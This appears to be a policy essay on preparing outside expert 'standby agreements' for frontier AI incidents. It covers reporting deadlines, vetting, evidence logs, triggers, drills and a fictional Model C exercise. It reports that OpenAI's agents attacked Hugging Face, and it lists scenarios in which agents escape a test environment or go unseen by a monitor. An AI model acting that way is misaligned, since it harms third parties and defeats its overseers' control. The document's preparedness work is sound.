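Outside investigators reached OpenAI nine days after the company traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. A developer can shorten such a delay by choosing and vetting experts, signing terms and rehearsing before anything goes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the attack, argues that companies with response playbooks, tested escalation procedures and "pre-established relationships" with outsiders are better placed than companies that build these under pressure. It gives no data, but the nine-day delay at OpenAI supports its argument.

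### Weeks to hire, days to respond

The EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for finding evaluators and another 20 for their work. That is eight weeks, not counting the time needed to negotiate a contract. Samwald and colleagues set much shorter deadlines for reporting a serious incident. These deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, and allow for exceptional circumstances.

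| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Comparing these figures is an inference, because the Code doesn't compare them. Both 20-day periods are examples for testing before a release, and a sensible company wouldn't spend a month advertising during an emergency. The first report doesn't need outside experts either. It covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm and the chain of events, and the developer can record what it doesn't yet know. The root-cause analysis can come later. The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that assume a finished analysis, and the Code mostly avoids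 them.

Outsiders would matter most for the later reports. After a cybersecurity breach, the first report is due by day 5 and updates must follow at least every four weeks, so by day 33 and day 61. A developer that opened a 20-day call on the first day would close it on day 28 and have its evaluation on day 56, so the AI Office might wait two months for any outside finding. Experts who started on day 2 could contribute to the first update and perhaps correct a mistake in the initial report.

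California and New York set even shorter deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that New York's law will allow 72 hours for safety incidents.

None of these rules appears to require a developer to name outside responders in advance. The Code's commitment on serious incidents requires developers to have processes and resources that fit an incident's severity, but lets them decide who does the work. By contrast, American law has since 1990 required the operators of oil tankers and many oil facilities to show, by contract or other approved means, that private crews and equipment are available for a worst-case spill. An AI law could copy that requirement without specifying how the experts should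 investigate.

### What a standby agreement contains

Many companies already have a cybersecurity retainer, under which they pay a security firm an annual fee and the firm promises to start work within a set number of hours after a call. Clients can often use leftover prepaid hours for training or exercises. A standby agreement for AI is a similar arrangement with named experts on model behaviour, biology and other risks. It needs more detail than a cybersecurity retainer because the experts may handle a dangerous model and the public has an interest in what they find.

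The agreement should name an expert for each area of risk, and a substitute from a different organisation. For a suspected biological danger, the developer might name a virologist at one institute and a biosecurity team at another, along with an engineer who can draw out the model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum also lists outside lawyers, forensic consultants and cybersecurity contractors, who would check whether a human attacker was behind the incident. Specialists in manipulation are scarce, and it would be better to leave that place on the list empty than to fill it with a cyber expert.

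**Vetting** can take weeks, so the developer should finish background checks and security reviews at the start and repeat them every year. On the day of an emergency, it should also quickly check again for conflicts of interest. One expert may have accepted a job at a competitor since signing. Another may have tested the same model before release and missed the problem; that expert can explain the earlier test but shouldn't lead an investigation into why it failed.

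**Confidentiality and liability** terms will take the lawyers longest. The agreement could cap an expert's liability for honest mistakes at an amount that insurance covers, while leaving the expert responsible for leaks. A standby agreement may also make findings harder to keep from a court. A judge ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach, partly because the bank already had the consultant on retainer and would probably have wanted a similar report anyway. Company lawyers won't like that risk, but they can raise their objections before an emergency.

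**Access** should be ready before an emergency. The developer can create accounts and keep them disabled until needed, and set aside company laptops and a secure room. It can also agree processing limits and decide which AI models the experts may use for analysis. The July investigators lost time to OpenAI's limits and to the cyber safeguards on the model they used to read transcripts.

**Evidence** can disappear before the experts arrive. The Code's recitals warn that information about an incident is often scattered, and that companies may lose or overwrite it before they notice the incident. The agreement should therefore list what the company records continuously, including the time of every action, the exact model version, its instructions and tools, and the settings of its safeguards. It should also cover how long the company keeps these logs, so that they aren't deleted before they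 can be shared, and whether it keeps an isolated, runnable copy of any model it shuts down.

**Triggers** decide when the clock starts. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. A developer could write its own, for example:

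- An agent reaches a system outside its test environment.
- A model unexpectedly scores above a danger threshold shortly before launch.
- Staff find that a monitor has missed a large group of agents for more than a day.
- Another company reports an attack that may have come from the developer's systems.

A developer should call for outside help when it suspects that its model caused harm, because if it waits for proof, it may be examining the evidence alone during the days when help would be most useful. The Code's reporting deadlines also apply when a developer suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm.

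The duty officer, the head of safety and the board's safety committee should each have the power to call the outside experts. If only the chief executive can do it, the decision rests with the person who has most to lose from a delayed launch. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional company where worried employees could have warned the government but didn't know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. Staff need a number they can ring, even if somebody else decides whether to call the experts.

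**Payment** can combine an annual fee for keeping experts available with a fixed hourly rate for their work, both due whatever they find. An organisation like METR, which refuses payment from developers, would need other funding for its time on call.

The **right to publish** is easiest to negotiate before anyone knows what the developer might want to hide. The agreement might list the kinds of information the developer can remove and give it five business days to do so, after which the experts can publish. Wijk and colleagues opened their August report with a short statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without readers being told. Every standby agreement could require a similar statement.

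Finally, the developer needs **contacts in government** who can receive sensitive material at night. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible for the July attack. Wasil and colleagues had proposed a government hotline staffed by people trained to handle AI emergencies, along with response plans and regular drills. Officials have to decide whether to warn hospitals or restrict a product, and the experts can advise them on what the model did. The contact list should also include other developers, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on a rival's. The Forum's members have already agreed to share such weaknesses.

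### How China prepares

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention, according to Zhang and colleagues. Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs of them, responding, and rebuilding. Authorities have used this system for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents.

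In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, adapted the phases to generative AI services. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* says providers should prepare response strategies and separate measures for different kinds and levels of incident. The guide also recommends a response team, regular training and drills, and outside cooperation to complement the company's own technical defences. It calls for immediate reporting of incidents at the three most serious of its four levels.

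The guide is much better on procedure than on frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) gives mass leakage of sensitive personal data as an example of the second-highest level. The guide mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and doesn't cover loss of control, so a company could follow it carefully and never rehearse for agents that escape a test and attack another firm. The guide's duty officer, response team and reporting line would still be useful if that happened.

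Zhang and colleagues suggest that a company in an emergency might call on "pre-vetted external experts" from government or independent organisations, who could advise it or help repair vulnerable models. This is close to a standby agreement, but China does not require it. The Chinese government's interest seems to have lasted. President Xi Jinping again called for early warning and emergency response systems in a 2026 speech, quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American AI safety nonprofit.

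### From a discussion to a live test

The cheapest exercise is a discussion around a table. An organiser describes an emergency, adds bad news every half hour, and asks people what they would do. It takes an afternoon and quickly exposes disagreements about who is in charge.

RAND has run several exercises of this kind for governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to assess the model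 and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. Experts already under contract could have given them a second opinion.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another series, in which 119 participants took part in ten exercises about an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic. Their recommendations depended heavily on whether they thought AI changed biological threats completely or only made existing ones worse. People are unlikely to settle that question during an emergency, but a developer could at least ask its biologists beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

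A discussion can't test whether experts can be reached or whether their access works, so a developer also needs practical tests. In a call-out drill, somebody rings every named expert without warning, perhaps on a Sunday, and records who answers. In a live access test, the experts travel to the office or sign in remotely, open harmless files in the prepared workspace, and run a model. These tests reveal expired accounts and missing permissions that would waste the first day of a real emergency. A full exercise combines all of this with decisions by the people who would make them in an emergency.

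### An exercise, hour by hour

Suppose that, in an exercise, a developer plans to release a fictional model, Model C, at 9 a.m. on Thursday. The exercise begins at 9 a.m. on Monday. An in-house tester using a version without safeguards seems to have found that the model can fix failed experiments for growing a virus. The organisers based all the test material on a virus that infects only bacteria, so a leak would do no harm, but everyone must handle the material as if it were dangerous.

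| Hour | What happens | What the organisers check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tester tells the duty officer that Model C fixed a protocol the previous model couldn't | Does the officer recognise a trigger? |
| 1 | Staff freeze the model version and save the prompts, answers, tools and settings | Can anyone still change or delete them? |
| 2 | The named virologist is on a flight, so the officer calls the substitute | Does the substitute answer, and have any new conflicts? |
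| 4 | The substitute signs in and opens the saved answers | Do the account and permissions work? |
| 6 | The substitute asks to run the previous model, which the agreement doesn't mention | Who can approve this, and how fast? |
| 8–22 | An engineer repeats the task with both models, and a second biologist grades the answers without knowing which model wrote them | Does the finding survive, and does the overnight handover work? |
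| 24 | The experts send a one-page note separating what they saw from what they infer | Do the uncertainties reach the executives? |
| 26 | The developer rings its government contact | Can the official receive sensitive biology? |
| 28 | A journalist asks whether the launch is late | Who answers, and with what facts? |
| 32 | Executives decide whether to launch, restrict or delay | Do they follow the written rules and record objections? |
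| 48 | Everyone reviews the exercise | Does each fault have an owner and a date for repair? |

The organisers have hidden the fact that the in-house tester gave Model C a new search tool that the previous model didn't have. The previous model, which customers already use, repairs the protocol just as well with the same tool. The experts can discover this only if somebody approves their request at hour 6. Otherwise they will credit Model C with the whole improvement, and the executives may delay Model C while leaving the existing danger on the market. The better decision is to withhold the tool from both models until safeguards are ready.

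Nobody has been harmed in this scenario, so the Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents wouldn't apply. The deadline is instead the launch, because under the Code the developer must still determine that the biological risk is acceptable before putting Model C on the market. If the experts need another week, the developer should delay the launch.

The developer can then compare its performance from one exercise to the next:

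- **Time to first expert access**, from the first alert until an outsider opens the evidence. In the exercise, this takes four hours.
- **Time to adequate evidence**, until the experts have the material they need to answer the question. Here this depends on when they can run the previous model.
- **Reach**, the share of risk areas for which an expert or substitute answers within two hours.
- **Time to decision**, from the first alert until somebody with the authority to delay the launch makes a choice.
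- **Repairs**, the share of faults from the last exercise that the company has fixed.

The starting point matters when measuring these times. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an internal tool raised an alarm about unusual activity on 19 July, a day before OpenAI found evidence against its own agents. Experts first got access ten days after the alarm. Their third visit, when they finally had most of the relevant transcripts, began 17 days later. A company that measured only the time to first access could improve that figure by letting experts in early but giving them little to examine.

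### Whether practice helps

The best evidence for preparation comes from outside AI. In 2013, Arriaga and colleagues put 17 American operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with written crisis checklists and 23% without them. The comparison was controlled, which is rare in emergency planning, but it tested checklists rather than rehearsal. Cardiac arrests are also much better understood than rogue AI agents, so the results may not carry over fully.

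Cybersecurity has more relevant but weaker data. In IBM's 2022 survey of data breaches, the average breach cost $3.26 million at organisations with a response team and a regularly tested plan, and $5.92 million at those with neither. Organisations that test their plans are probably more careful in other ways, so practice may account for only part of the gap.

Exercises can also reveal problems that nobody then fixes. In July 2004, American officials rehearsed for a hurricane that would flood New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, before they had finished the resulting plans, and the response was notoriously poor.

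The AI exercises provide even less evidence about real performance. RAND's sessions, including the four described by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, placed participants in simulated government meetings. They are useful for finding gaps in plans, but they didn't test a developer's standby contract or measure whether participants later handled a real incident better. Somani and colleagues still recommend regular training exercises for developers, which is reasonable because a call-out drill costs little. A company that wanted better evidence could run surprise access tests before and after a year of practice and publish how long each took.

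### Standing ties and stale contracts

An expert who receives an annual fee has a reason to keep the client happy. Under the Code, a large enough fee could also mean that an evaluator no longer counts as independent, which would disqualify it from testing the same company's models before release. It would help to pay the fee from a pooled fund, limit it to a small share of the evaluator's income, and change the lead expert every few years.

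But the problem exists even without an agreement. Wijk and colleagues had no retainer from OpenAI, and concern about future invitations still affected some of their judgement calls. A company choosing an investigator after an incident also knows roughly what the investigator will find, and has every reason to pick a lenient one. Picking a friendly expert is harder before the incident has happened. The agreement could make it harder still by letting the board's safety committee, or a government body, choose between the named expert and the substitute.

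Agreements also go out of date. BP's 2009 plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. The plan became a national embarrassment after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. An AI agreement could become outdated even faster, because developers replace models every few months and experts keep leaving to work for developers. Calling every contact quarterly would catch most of the phone numbers that no longer work. The agreement could also expire after a year unless the experts have passed a live access test on the company's current systems.

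### One team, several emergencies

With so few qualified evaluators, several developers may put the same people on their lists. Suppose five developers rely on one team that can handle a single emergency at a time. Each developer has a 10% chance of needing it in any given month, independently of the others, and each emergency occupies the team for that month. The chance that at least two developers need the team in the same month is:

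1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 8%

The chance of at least one such clash over a year is about 64%. Even if each developer's monthly chance is only 5%, the yearly chance of a clash is about 24%. Real emergencies may also cluster, because companies use similar software and the same trick may work on several models. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed its incidents nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and both companies turned to METR.

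Experts should tell each client how many others they have promised to help, and refuse new agreements beyond a fixed number. If two clients call at once, experts should respond to the more dangerous incident first, regardless of who pays more. A confidential register, held by the AI Office or a similar body, would show when several emergency plans depend on the same few people. Developers could also pay for trainees to join the exercises, since a biologist who has practised several times with a company's systems would be far more useful in an emergency than an eminent professor who has never used them.

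### Readiness as an excuse

A company with a good emergency plan might take more risks. An executive could argue that a model can be released because experts are under contract, the practice exercise went well, and help could arrive within hours. The plan might also reassure customers and regulators, especially if they don't check what the experts could do after arriving.

The developer can guard against this by deciding on each release as if the standby agreement didn't exist. If the risk is unacceptable without emergency help, the model isn't ready. The agreement can reduce the damage if that judgement is wrong, but it shouldn't count as a safeguard against a risk the developer already knows about. An outside auditor could check the release documents for any sign that the developer counted it as one.

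This rule matters most where a response can undo very little. In the second part of the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues introduced a rival model that had similar abilities, few safeguards and weights that anyone could download. The officials lost the leverage they had held over FlowGPT's developer. Experts on standby could still study such a model and help protect its likely targets, but couldn't recall the downloaded copies.
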